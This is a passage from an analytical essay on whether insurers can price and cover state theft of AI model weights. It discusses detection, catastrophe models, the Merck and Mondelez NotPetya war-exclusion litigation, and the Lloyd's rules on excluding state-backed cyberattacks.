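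Better detection can then make a developer look worse to an insurer. Suppose the developer installs better monitoring and now detects 60% of thefts, but only after the files have gone. The insurer's expected loss doubles to $3 million, so an accurate premium would be higher, although no more weights are stolen than before. In practice, better monitoring would probably also stop some thefts and earn the developer a discount for other kinds of claim, so the premium might rise less or even fall. But insurers would still save money when thefts go undetected, while regulators would want developers to detect them.

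Ordinary claims data have a milder version of this problem. Currat and colleagues note that many victims don't disclose incidents because they fear for their reputation or are unsure of the law, and that months can pass between a break-in and its discovery.

### Attackers who choose and adapt

Insurers can use past storms to predict future ones partly because a hurricane's path does not depend on which houses have the weakest roofs. CyberCube, a company that models cyber catastrophes, names active adversaries as one of the main differences between cyber risk and natural disasters.

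The chance that a state will steal a model depends on how badly it wants that model, which may change when a rival developer releases a better one. It also depends on other developers' security. If five of six developers greatly improve their defences, the sixth may face more attacks without having changed anything. An underwriter who examined only the sixth company would miss this. A government could also leave a developer alone for years and then, for political reasons, make it a top priority in a week, which the developer's claims history would not have predicted.

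Actuaries call a risk non-stationary when its frequency or severity changes over time, which makes old data misleading. Even ordinary cyber losses are non-stationary. In Verizon's data, the median loss rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while American consumer prices rose by about 23%.

AI may now be speeding up changes in how often attacks occur. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working attacks on them without expert help. Currat and colleagues report that it produced working attacks 181 times on a set of flaws in Firefox, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous model. All the claims in Verizon's study come from incidents before that announcement. Defenders can use such models too, and Currat and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. But an insurer would be unwise to assume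 that the attack rates of 2019 to 2025 still apply.

### Accumulation risk

Insurers usually say they fear state attacks because of accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes many claims at once. Three companies supply more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, so an attack on one of them could interrupt thousands of insured businesses. Verizon's data offer limited evidence of the possible cost. Attacks and serious faults in widely used software caused only 2% of claims, but the top 2.5% of those losses exceeded $100 million each, and the true losses were higher because the policies had reached their limits.

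In September 2026, Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, concluded that extreme cyber accumulation, like pandemics, "by definition" exceeds what private insurers can bear. In the study, conducted with the London School of Economics and described by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, it recommends layers of cover from insurers, investors and governments. The study's evidence comes from the risks that 91 large American companies listed in their annual filings. These filings are good evidence of what companies worry about and how they think those risks are connected, but not of how much insurers could pay. If "extreme" means too big for private insurers, the conclusion is true by definition but doesn't show how large a loss they could bear.

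*Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) is the most useful source for a loss estimate because it publishes its assumptions. It describes a model that the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re built together. They applied three hypothetical malware attacks to an invented portfolio of 20,000 policies that resembled the world market.

An attack has to get through four steps: entering the company's network, gaining greater privileges, spreading to other machines and causing damage. At each step, the model has a percentage of companies that are exposed and a chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying these through all four steps gives the share of companies that lose business. For each of those companies:

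lost business = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage

With invented figures, a company that earns $1 million a day, loses half of that for ten days and has a gross margin of 40% loses $2 million. The model adds the cost of investigation and repair, then applies the policy's deductible and limit. It also includes smaller losses for companies that stopped the attack partway and for companies whose suppliers were hit. Scaled up to a world market with $14 billion in yearly premiums, the results were:

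| Scenario | Loss as a share of yearly premiums | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers hide malware in widely used software | 200% | $28 billion |
| Malware spreads by itself from company to company | 247% | about $35 billion |
| Attackers target industries that depend on computer-controlled machinery | 92% | about $13 billion |

The modelled losses depend most on the share of companies affected, which the modellers set by expert judgement. When they raised this share by 50%, losses rose by 50%, which would take the worst scenario to about 370% of premiums. They chose values close to the highest they thought technically possible. They also stress that nobody can objectively assign a probability to these scenarios, so the model provides the severity needed for the pricing formula but not the frequency.

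Other modellers do attach probabilities, for example by estimating the loss that should be exceeded in only one year out of 200. Coalition's *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* cites a comparison of several models by the broker Guy Carpenter, which put that loss for the whole market between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, considers cyber models immature and their results volatile and inconsistent.

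Still, even the top of that range would not wipe out the market. Munich Re (2024) concluded from the joint project that insurers could withstand a remote but plausible malware attack. Georgiou expects insurers' claims and expenses in the worst scenario to total around three times their premiums, a terrible year but one the market would survive. This does not contradict Swiss Re, because the model leaves out events such as widespread power failure, which ordinary cyber policies are likely to exclude anyway. "Too big to insure" therefore applies to only some large attacks.

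### Capacity and discernment

People who say that insurers cannot handle state attacks may mean that insurers do not have enough money to pay for the total loss (capacity), or that they cannot tell a well-defended company from a badly defended one (discernment). Currat and colleagues mainly make the capacity argument when they write that attacks by states may be uninsurable, because the losses are hard to spread and could be larger than insurers can bear.

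An insurer can have either ability without the other. After a major hurricane, home insurers in one state might run out of money even though they knew which houses had strong roofs. The theft of model weights seems to be the opposite case. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal estimate that the largest cyber limits for big companies are around $750 million. Suppose six developers each had cover for weight theft at that limit, and a state stole the weights of all six in one year. Insurers would owe $4.5 billion, about an eighth of the loss in Georgiou's worst scenario. It is also about 27% of the $16.4 billion in cyber premiums that Swiss Re expects worldwide in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). The harm to the developers and the public might be many times greater, but insurers would owe no more than the policy limits.

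So insurers could probably afford to cover weight theft, at least up to fixed limits, but it is much less clear that they could tell which developer was most likely to suffer it. Suppose three of the six developers are strong, each with a 2% yearly chance of theft, and three are weak, each with a 10% chance. If 30% of thefts are detected, there is a 58% chance that neither group will have had a detected theft after five years, so their claims records would probably look the same even though the weak developers are five times as likely to suffer a theft.

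Some evidence suggests that, even for ordinary attacks, insurers stop distinguishing between levels of security well below the level needed to withstand a state attack. Industry interviewees told Currat and colleagues that insurers seem to expect a minimum standard of security, but that clients gain nothing from going beyond a certain threshold. Insurers may be unable to recognise better security, may doubt that it reduces claims, or may not bother to reward it when competition is keeping prices low. Whatever the reason, a developer that spent heavily to go from good to exceptional security would see little reduction in its premium.

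The usual remedies for a lack of capacity make it easier for insurers to offer a policy, but don't help them decide whether a particular developer deserves one. Insurers can lower limits, sell some of the risk to investors, or buy reinsurance. Between 2022 and 2024, they passed on roughly 50% to 75% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers. Governments could also take on the largest losses.

### Can models and experts replace claims history?

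Insurers sell policies on risks with little claims history. Underwriters insuring a satellite on a new type of rocket can study the rocket's design, talk to its engineers and compare it with older rockets. Terrorism insurers can calculate the damage a bomb of a given size would do to nearby buildings and limit how much they insure in any one district. Supporters of cover for state attacks could reasonably argue that cyber underwriters shouldn't need decades of claims either.

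Underwriters could take the same approach with AI developers. They could use threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are doing, to judge which states are trying to get into AI companies and how. They could also start from a real attack and work out how it would have gone elsewhere. Lloyd's *Cyber attack* recommends this kind of counterfactual thinking over relying on past events. For example, an underwriter could take the 2023 Russian break-in at Microsoft and trace how far the same intruders would have got inside each developer. If they would have reached the model weights at one company but been stopped at an isolated network at another, the underwriter could conclude that the second company is better protected against that attack without needing 199 developer-years of data.

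Insurers can use this approach without claims data to judge large differences between companies, such as whether the weights are on an isolated network. Turning the comparison into a price is harder. Suppose an expert gives a state a 50% chance of getting through each of four barriers. The chance of getting through all four is about 6%. A second expert who says 70% for each barrier gets 24%, nearly four times as high, although the two estimates for each barrier seem fairly close. Both figures assume a single attempt. If the state could make ten independent attempts, the first expert's estimate would rise to about 48%.

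Satellite insurers can correct such errors because they soon learn whether a launch has failed, and the laws of physics do not change when rockets improve. An underwriter who is consistently too optimistic will find out within a few dozen launches. Terrorism is closer to state hacking because terrorists also choose their targets and adapt. But terrorist attacks are seldom secret, and terrorism models are better at estimating damage than at predicting when or where an attack will come. Terrorism insurers cope largely by limiting how much they could lose in one place, often with government help. Their success is evidence that insurers can manage capacity without a good estimate of frequency, but not that they can tell which of two well-guarded buildings would keep out a determined attacker.

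Cyber modellers rely on experts for much the same reason. CyberCube and Munich Re surveyed specialists in 2025 because there had been so few extreme events on which to base their models' assumptions. Araullo (2025) reports in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* that respondents widely agreed a major malware attack could affect 25% of the world's systems, with about 15% fully compromised. That agreement is useful, but experts who have never seen such an attack could all be wrong in the same direction. The experts RAND interviewed did not even agree on whether anyone could stop an OC5 operation.

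The models also concentrate on attacks that spread widely, whereas a theft of weights would target one company or a handful. Attacks on several chosen companies are more like weight theft, and in the Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, AXIS, Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re call them the "missing link" of cyber catastrophe models. Threat intelligence can fill part of the gap, but it is best at describing operations that have been detected, and intelligence agencies may not share what they know about the most capable attackers.

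Underwriters could get quicker feedback by hiring a team to try to steal the weights. Each test would produce a result within months, and a series of tests could correct an overconfident underwriter, much as launches do in satellite insurance. A large developer and its insurers could plausibly pay up to $10 million for a test on the scale of an OC4 operation, but no insurer could hire a team capable of an OC5 operation.

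## What did the courts decide about NotPetya and the war exclusion?

Insurers have already faced very large claims from an attack that governments blamed on Russia. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of countries. Two of the victims, the drug company Merck and the snack maker Mondelez, claimed on their property insurance. Their insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' war exclusions. Merck won in two courts and then settled with the last of its insurers. Mondelez settled during its trial. No court ruled on whether Russia was responsible or on how well either company had protected itself.

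### How NotPetya reached Merck

The fullest public account of the NotPetya intrusion is the opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Companies in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E. Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. By mid-April 2017, intruders had broken into the systems of M.E. Doc's maker and built backdoors into its software updates. A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for updates and received the altered ones. The intruders could then send commands to Merck's network and collect information about it through traffic that looked like routine update checks.

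On June 27 NotPetya infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in total. It encrypted data and left the machines unusable, which disrupted Merck's manufacturing, research and sales. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

NotPetya looked like criminal extortion but worked as a tool for destroying data. Infected machines displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a commentary for insurers by the law firm Kennedys, explains that paying could not help because NotPetya had no key that could unlock the files. The attack reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer.

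In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and several allies did the same. In 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Insurers will rarely have better public evidence that a state was behind an attack.

### What the insurers had promised

Merck had no cyber insurance policy, but it had "all risks" property insurance, which covers damage from any cause that the policy does not exclude. Its 2017–18 program had 26 policies in three layers, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Each insurer took a percentage of one or more layers. Merck and its captive insurer, International Indemnity, later sued together.

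Although these were property policies, they defined physical damage to include the destruction or corruption of computer data. Another clause covered losses when a malicious act stopped Merck's computers from working. The insurers had therefore agreed to cover damage from malicious software and could avoid paying only by showing that an exclusion applied.

The insurers relied on an exclusion for losses caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war". The action had to come from a government or sovereign power, from military, naval or air forces, or from an agent of one of these.

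Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers first sent a reservation of rights, a letter warning that they might later refuse to pay. They did not expressly raise the war exclusion until March 2018, the month after the American and British announcements. Merck sued on August 2, and most of the insurers formally refused its claim on August 20. Their consultants at Kroll had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack.

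### The arguments

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya, so they relied on "hostile". They gave the word its broadest dictionary meaning, which includes "unfriendly" and "showing ill will or a desire to harm". On that reading, the exclusion applied to any loss that a government deliberately caused to hurt someone.

*NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (Liberatore, 2023) reports the arguments made to the appeal judges. James Rocap, for the insurance group AIG, said that Russia had released NotPetya to cripple Ukraine's government and main businesses, and he called Merck's losses "collateral damage". Laura Foggan, for a trade association of insurers, argued that insurers exclude whole categories of loss because nobody can list every future weapon.

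Mark Mosier, arguing for Merck, pointed out that a current dictionary defined war as the use of armed force and had a separate entry for cyberwar. He said that even if some cyberattacks could be acts of war, hiding malicious software in an accounting program and interrupting a business was not. Merck also disputed that the attack was an official act of the Russian state.

The presiding judge, Heidi Currier, asked how the action could be warlike when so much of the damage happened in the United States. More than 80% of Merck's losses were there. Her question showed how far the insurers were stretching the clause, but where damage happens is a poor test of whether something is an act of war, since weapons often hurt people who have no part in the conflict.

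### The trial ruling

Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on December 6, 2021, in a decision that became public on January 13, 2022. He granted partial summary judgment, meaning he decided this issue without a trial because no disputed fact could change the answer.

Walsh relied partly on the older cases, none of which resembled NotPetya. He also relied on the fact that the insurers had left the wording almost unchanged for years, even though they knew that cyberattacks were becoming more common and that some came from states. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply only to "traditional forms of warfare". According to an account quoted in *Merck Wins Insurance Lawsuit re NotPetya Attack* (Schneier, 2022), the court accepted that Merck was a knowledgeable buyer but saw no sign that anyone had negotiated this standard clause.

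### The appeal

More than 30 insurers were involved at the start, according to Claims Journal (2024). Eight remained by the time of the appeal, including one Lloyd's syndicate. They disputed $699,475,000 of cover, just under 40% of the program's total limits. The eight may have owed less than that, because the $1.4 billion loss minus the $150 million deductible left about $1.25 billion for all the policies to cover.

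The Appellate Division, New Jersey's mid-level appeals court, ruled for Merck on May 1, 2023. It started from the rule that a policyholder must show that its loss falls within the basic cover, but the insurer must show that an exclusion applies. New Jersey courts also read exclusions narrowly. If a clause can fairly mean two things, they choose the meaning that leaves the policyholder covered.

The judges applied those rules and rejected the insurers' definition of "hostile." They said that it stretched the word "to its outer limit" and that the clause did not mention government action motivated by ill will. In their view, the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action."

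They then checked this reading against history. The experts on both sides agreed that war exclusions are centuries old and that phrases like "hostile or warlike action" have appeared in them since the 1950s. The court reviewed disputes about these and similar clauses:

| Case | What happened | Did the court treat the loss as war? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt (1920) | A German submarine sank the *Lusitania*, killing a civilian passenger | Yes. A government's navy had acted during a war |
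| Queen Insurance (1922) | Two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy | No. Bad navigation caused the collision |
| Stanbery (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes, although Congress had not declared war |
| International Dairy (1970) | A flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and started a fire | Yes. An aircraft had dropped the flare in a military operation |
| Pan American (1974) | Hijackers seized an airliner, and an explosion destroyed it after everyone on board had got off | No. War meant hostilities between governments |
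| Holiday Inns (1983) | Factional fighting damaged a hotel in Beirut | No. The factions were not states or close to it |
| Diamond Shamrock (1992) | Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, injured American soldiers | Yes. The herbicide's purpose was to help fight the war |
| Universal Cable (2019) | Hamas rockets fired into Israel caused losses for a production company | No. Hamas was not acting as a government |

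The judges concluded from these cases that courts had applied such exclusions only to a clear war or concerted military action. They compared NotPetya to the convoy collision, where the ships were sailing together because of the war but the war did not make them collide. The judges thought the link between NotPetya and any military objective was similarly too weak, because NotPetya was "a non-military cyberattack against an accounting software provider".

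That comparison is not very convincing. Neither navigator in the convoy was trying to harm anyone, whereas one side in an armed conflict had apparently built NotPetya to do damage. The milk plant is a closer match and favors the insurers. The exclusion applied there because the flare was part of a military operation, even though it was not a weapon and the plant was not a target. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether NotPetya was also part of a military operation, and the judges assumed that it was not.

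### What the judges did not decide about Russia

The parties disagreed about whether a particular state or someone acting for it carried out the attack, a question known as attribution. Neither Walsh nor the appeal judges had to settle it. The appeal judges held that the clause did not apply to an attack on a non-military software company and its non-military customers, whether the attacker was a private person or a government.

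So the insurers' loss does not mean that their evidence against Russia was weak. Dyson (2022) complained that the trial ruling left unclear how much evidence a court would require, and the appeal did not settle this. The appeal judges also refused to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. A court could still apply the same wording to, for example, an attack that shut down air defenses just before a missile strike.

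### The settlement and the precedent

The insurers then asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to hear the case, and outsiders filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from people who are not parties to it. *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law* (Menapace and Kennedy, 2023), written in June to support the insurers' request, presented the views of former American officials and other specialists in the law of war. They argued that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, that the GRU had attacked Ukraine as part of it, and that M.E. Doc's maker was a route to the targets with little strategic value itself. They added that nobody would doubt a court could call a bombing hostile if it had made the same computers useless. They asked the court to take the case and send it back to the trial court for a full look at the facts. The court agreed to hear the appeal on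 July 19, 2023.

Other international lawyers supported Merck, arguing that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant armed force between states, and that the American government had been careful not to extend those terms to every kind of malicious computer activity. Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, written by one of these lawyers, explains a wider worry that definitions adopted for insurance could influence other areas of law.

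Menapace and Kennedy make the better argument about what NotPetya was, since it would be strange for a military intelligence unit to attack a small software company just to hurt that company. But the law of war does not determine what a drug company and its insurers meant by a standard clause in a property policy. In the Korean War case, the New Jersey court had refused to give "war" a technical legal meaning in a private contract, which weakens the international lawyers' arguments on both sides.

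The Supreme Court never chose between them because the remaining insurers settled on January 3, 2024, just before oral argument. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported that roughly $700 million was at stake, but the terms are confidential. The court dismissed the appeals later that month.

The settlement left the Appellate Division's ruling in place. Because the judges approved the ruling for publication, it binds trial courts in New Jersey, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. According to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), it was the first appellate ruling on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack, and many cyber policies had similar exclusions. The ruling is becoming less important because many insurers have since adopted clauses that specifically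 address cyberattacks by states.

### Mondelez and Zurich

The other well-known case produced no ruling on the exclusion. Mondelez, which owns Oreo and Cadbury, had an all-risks property policy from Zurich with a nearly identical war exclusion. NotPetya hit 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops, and the company claimed more than $100 million.

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bradbury, 2023) reconstructs the dispute from court records. Zurich refused Mondelez's claim. According to Mondelez, Zurich then changed its mind and promised a first payment of $10 million. It wanted the right to take back some of the money but dropped that demand when Mondelez objected. Mondelez said Zurich never paid. In October 2018 Zurich went back to relying on the exclusion, and Mondelez sued in Illinois.

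The trial began in October 2022. On October 27, the day it was due to close, Mondelez and Zurich announced a settlement (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, told Bradbury that insurers had probably expected to win the NotPetya cases easily because so many governments had blamed Russia. She guessed, plausibly, that Merck's victory at trial level had helped persuade the two companies to settle.

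If Mondelez's account of Zurich's changes of position is right, the insurer was unsure for months whether the exclusion in its own policy applied.

### Did the insurers deserve to lose?

Policyholders tend to see the Merck ruling as simply holding insurers to the wording of their policies. Pastor and Strutt (2023) made this case in *Brief of Amici Curiae* for groups that included manufacturers and drug companies. Since 2003, insurers had been able to add a standard clause, CL380, which excludes losses from the use of a computer or malicious code "as a means of inflicting harm". None of the eight insurers had put it in Merck's policies. They had sold Merck cover for corrupted data, and policyholders argue that they gave an old clause a new meaning when Merck made its claim.

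Pastor and Strutt also collected awkward statements from the industry. An executive at Marsh, the insurance broker, said that cyber insurers had long paid for attacks that people blamed on states. Tracie Grella, AIG's global head of cyber insurance, said in 2019 that "we are not aware of any claim that's been denied for NotPetya." By then Merck was suing an AIG company, but that company had reserved its rights, while most of the other insurers had refused the claim outright. Grella may also have meant only cyber policies.

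Kennedys thinks the trial ruling was wrong. It argues that the exclusion does not list bombs, airplanes or rockets either, yet no one doubts that a state's use of them would trigger it. The clause also does not contain the word "traditional". Almost all the cases Walsh relied on predate the internet, so it is not surprising that none involved a cyberattack. Kennedys also complains that Walsh quoted a definition of "hostile" but never explained why NotPetya did not meet it.

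The appeal judges replaced "traditional" warfare with "military action", but the exclusion does not explicitly require military action. It lists governments and armed forces separately, which suggests that a government could take hostile action without using its forces. But the insurers' definition would have excluded almost any harm that a government did on purpose, including a burglary by one of its agents. A buyer would probably not expect that from the phrase "hostile or warlike action".

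CL380 is less damaging to the insurers' case than Pastor and Strutt suggest. It excludes harm from malicious software whoever wrote it, and an insurer might reasonably have wanted to exclude states' attacks but still cover criminals'. Pastor and Strutt are also too quick to call the newer clauses a "tacit admission" that the old one did not apply, since a company that loses in court will usually rewrite its contract even if it still thinks it was right.

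Still, the result seems correct under New Jersey's rules. The insurers had to show that the exclusion clearly applied, and several people in their own industry had said publicly that it was unclear. An executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler called it a "gray area". The judges could have ruled for Merck on that ground without describing NotPetya as non-military.

### What the cases show about insurers as judges of security

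The legal argument had almost nothing to do with a company's defenses. The judges had to decide what "hostile" meant, and their answer would have been the same however good the company's security was. Merck's insurers lost, but neither outcome would have shown whether Merck had been careful.

The underwriters may have known little about Merck's defenses, because these were property policies, which large companies buy mainly to cover their factories, warehouses and stock. Craig Dunn of the broker Aon made a similar point about Mondelez in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, calling its policy "a property policy that provided some cover for cyber events". According to Wolff, companies turn to property insurance after a huge cyberattack partly because its limits are much higher than those of cyber policies. So most of the insurance money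 at risk from NotPetya may have been in policies written by underwriters who didn't specialize in cyber risk. Cyber underwriters would probably have asked more questions, so it would be unfair to judge them by this episode.

NotPetya infected 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds, which suggests that the company had few internal barriers between its computers. Even without knowing Russia's plans for Ukraine, an underwriter with access to the network might have noticed this and realized that one infected office could bring down the whole company. This is an example of a security judgment that an insurer could make and that would matter in a state attack.

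The insurer would learn little from it about theft by a state that had targeted the company. The GRU does not seem to have cared whether NotPetya reached Merck, and if Merck had stopped the malware at the Ukrainian server, the attackers would have had no reason to try again. A state that wanted a particular developer's model weights would keep trying. It would also try to stay hidden, whereas NotPetya was obvious within minutes and governments named the culprit within eight months.

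Insurers' reaction is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on their judgment. They began to insist on better security when ransomware losses rose after 2019, but much of the public discussion after NotPetya was about contract wording. The insurance lawyer Vince Vitkowsky told Insurance Journal (2022) that war exclusions in every kind of policy needed to explicitly address state-sponsored attacks. Kennedys advised insurers to consider comprehensive cyber exclusions in all their other policies. Chris Storer, head of Munich Re's cyber center, said that insurers who did not update their war wording were "running a material risk".

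Some insurers may also have tightened their security requirements. But the argument for trusting insurers is that the prospect of a large loss gives them a reason to examine their clients carefully. In this case, it also gave them a reason to stop covering the loss. Rewriting a clause is much cheaper than finding out which clients could survive a GRU operation, and an insurer can use the new clause for every client.

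## Which state-backed attacks does Lloyd's require insurers to exclude?

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London made the best-known of these wording changes when it told its syndicates to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. Syndicates must exclude attacks that form part of a war. Outside war, they must exclude only attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. They can still cover a company's losses when a foreign state spies on it or wipes its computers in peacetime, so the rule is narrower than the ban on covering any state attack that many reports described.

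### The five requirements

Lloyd's instructs syndicates through market bulletins. Bulletin Y5381, of August 16, 2022, applied to standalone cyber policies that started or renewed from March 31, 2023. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*, a law firm's guide, lists its five minimum requirements. In plainer words, the exclusion has to:

1. remove losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy already has a separate war exclusion;
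2. remove losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
3. make clear whether the policy covers computers outside the impaired state;
4. give the insurer and the client a "robust basis" for agreeing which state was behind an attack;
5. define all its key terms clearly.

Outside war, Lloyd's requires insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that reach a threshold it calls "significant impairment". Suppose a state shuts down Poland's payment system for weeks, and the same malware spreads to a retailer in Canada. A syndicate must exclude the losses in Poland. It can choose whether to cover the Canadian retailer, as long as the policy is clear about it.

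Lloyd's gave accumulation risk as its reason, warning that losses from a spreading attack could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb". Turk (2024), the market's chief underwriting officer, later explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that Lloyd's had singled out states because a state may attack in order to disrupt another country, and so may design its attacks to make whole systems fail. She accepted that some state attacks pose no such danger and that systemic losses can have other causes.

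Those concessions are important because, in the malware model that Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re built, losses depended mostly on how many companies the malware reached. Insurers would owe the same amount whether criminals or an intelligence agency had released it. The attacker's identity is therefore only a rough guide to accumulation risk, the risk of many claims at once. Significant impairment is a better guide, since an attack that cripples a country will probably affect many policyholders together.

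### How the rule became "no cover for state attacks"

Insurance Times' *Briefing* (2023) described the Lloyd's rule as one about "particularly serious" state-backed attacks, which was more accurate than some other accounts. Computing's *No cyber insurance for state attacks is 'responsible'* reported that Lloyd's would no longer pay out for state-backed attacks at all. The law firm Browne Jacobson told its readers that standalone policies had to exclude state-backed cyberattacks, then listed the narrower requirements a few lines later. Lloyd's was partly responsible for these broad descriptions, because its bulletin gives the limits only in the list of requirements. The general instruction, quoted in Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022), was to include "a suitable clause excluding liability for losses arising from any state backed cyber-attack".

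A syndicate may still cover many state-backed attacks, including ones like those in a case from August 2026. American prosecutors charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian firm, with breaking into 144 American universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies. The campaign ran until at least December 2017, and the prosecutors said the group did much of this work for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It stole more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property from the universities, and the companies spent more than $20 million on investigation and repair. Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, concludes that victims of similar attacks could probably claim. This is true under most clauses, because the thefts were expensive for the victims but did not stop the United States from functioning.

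Lloyd's has never required everyone to use the same exclusion wording, though Rosanes also describes one exclusion, LMA5567, as compulsory. Lloyd's (2022) told an American federal advisory committee in December 2022 that a managing agent could ask for an exemption if its clause did not meet the requirements.

### Seven types of clause

By 2024 insurers, brokers and law firms had written dozens of different exclusions. Bulletin Y5433, which Turk issued on May 14, 2024, sorted them into seven types and banned some of them:

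| Type | What the policy excludes | Can Lloyd's syndicates use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks, in war or outside it | Yes |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war. Outside war, all losses from attacks that cause significant impairment, wherever the client's computers are | Yes |
| 3 | The same as type 2, except that outside war it covers losses that occur outside the impaired state | Yes |
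| 4 | The same as type 3, except that it also covers war-related attacks outside the warring states | No, not for policies starting since January 1, 2025 |
| 5 | The same as type 2 or 3, but with different tests in place of significant impairment: whether a state responded with force, and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure | Yes |
| 6 | Varies. These clauses fall short of the requirements, but Lloyd's temporarily allowed them | Only until the existing permission expires |
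| 7 | Varies. The clause falls short of the requirements, or the policy has none | No. The ban began on July 1, 2024 for insurance and January 1, 2025 for reinsurance |

Type 4 clauses had met the 2022 requirements, but Lloyd's later banned them because it decided that they exposed the market to more risk than it wanted. During 2024, only syndicates that Lloyd's had rated "Advanced" could use them, and only to renew existing policies. A syndicate that wants to cover war-related attacks now has to do so openly, for example through a separate product.

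Managing agents report to Lloyd's twice a year which types they have used, so Lloyd's can track how much of each kind of risk the market has taken on. The bulletin also covers reinsurance, so a syndicate cannot avoid the rule by reinsuring another insurer's broader policy.

No later bulletin seems to have replaced Y5381 and Y5433. In August 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the managing agents, still based its classification of clauses on them. The association checks new clauses for compliance but does not promise that they will hold up in a dispute, which depends on the law that governs the policy and the facts of the attack.

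Its list, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), suggests that few insurers wanted to exclude every state attack. About 20 of the listed clauses are type 3, and the only type 1 clauses are the association's own model clauses. However, the list shows which clauses insurers and brokers submitted for checking, not how many policies contain each one.

Policies of the same type can also differ in what they cover. In one of the association's type 2 models, the insurer can fill in a coverage limit for state-backed attacks that are neither part of a war nor serious enough to impair a state. If the insurer leaves the space blank, Jenner & Block notes, the policy does not cover those attacks. The client then effectively has a type 1 exclusion.

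Other variations help the insured company. Under one of Zurich's clauses and several of AIG's, the exclusion for significant impairment does not apply if the attack affects only that company. This could matter to a company so important that an attack on it alone might damage national security. The association warns managing agents who offer such cover that Lloyd's will want to know how they control the risk.

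### Insurers outside Lloyd's

Lloyd's can give orders only to its own syndicates, but its rule has influenced other insurers. AIG, Zurich, Chubb and AXA XL all have clauses on the association's list, as do the large brokers Marsh, Aon and WTW. These companies have a practical reason to follow the rule, because a large client may need cover from several insurers, and a Lloyd's syndicate can take part only if the exclusion meets Lloyd's requirements.

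According to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still have exclusions identical or close to NMA464, a standard war clause that insurers have used since before the Second World War. NMA464 was not written with computers in mind, so a policyholder with that wording could face much the same dispute that Merck had with its property insurers.

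According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some syndicates complained that the restrictions made them uncompetitive against insurers that did not have to follow them. A client that wanted broader cover could buy it elsewhere.

Brokers worried more about clarity. Dyson (2023) found clients and brokers "frustrated and confused" a few months after the rule took effect, and some buyers were reconsidering whether cyber insurance was worth having. He attributed this more to how Lloyd's had explained the rule than to the idea itself. Marsh took its clients' concerns to Munich Re, and the two worked on alternative wording.

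Marsh has also identified that one company's policies can contain different war exclusions, a problem that better explanation would not solve. Large companies buy cover in a "tower", a stack of policies in which each starts to pay once the losses exceed the limit of the policy below. Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, reports that some of Marsh's clients have five or more different war exclusions in one tower. For example, a company might have a type 3 clause in its first $50 million of cover and a type 1 clause in the next $50 million. If a state steals its data in peacetime and the loss is $80 million, the first insurer pays its $50 million and the second can refuse the remaining $30 million.

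Patrick Tiernan, then chief of markets at Lloyd's, told the *Financial Times* that the market was being responsible. He said insurers usually correct their wording only after a disaster, and that cyber insurance was still at an early stage. He added that covering state-backed attacks would force insurers to hold more capital to guard against bankruptcy, according to City A.M.'s *Lloyd's of London says state-backed cyberattack policy is 'responsible'*.

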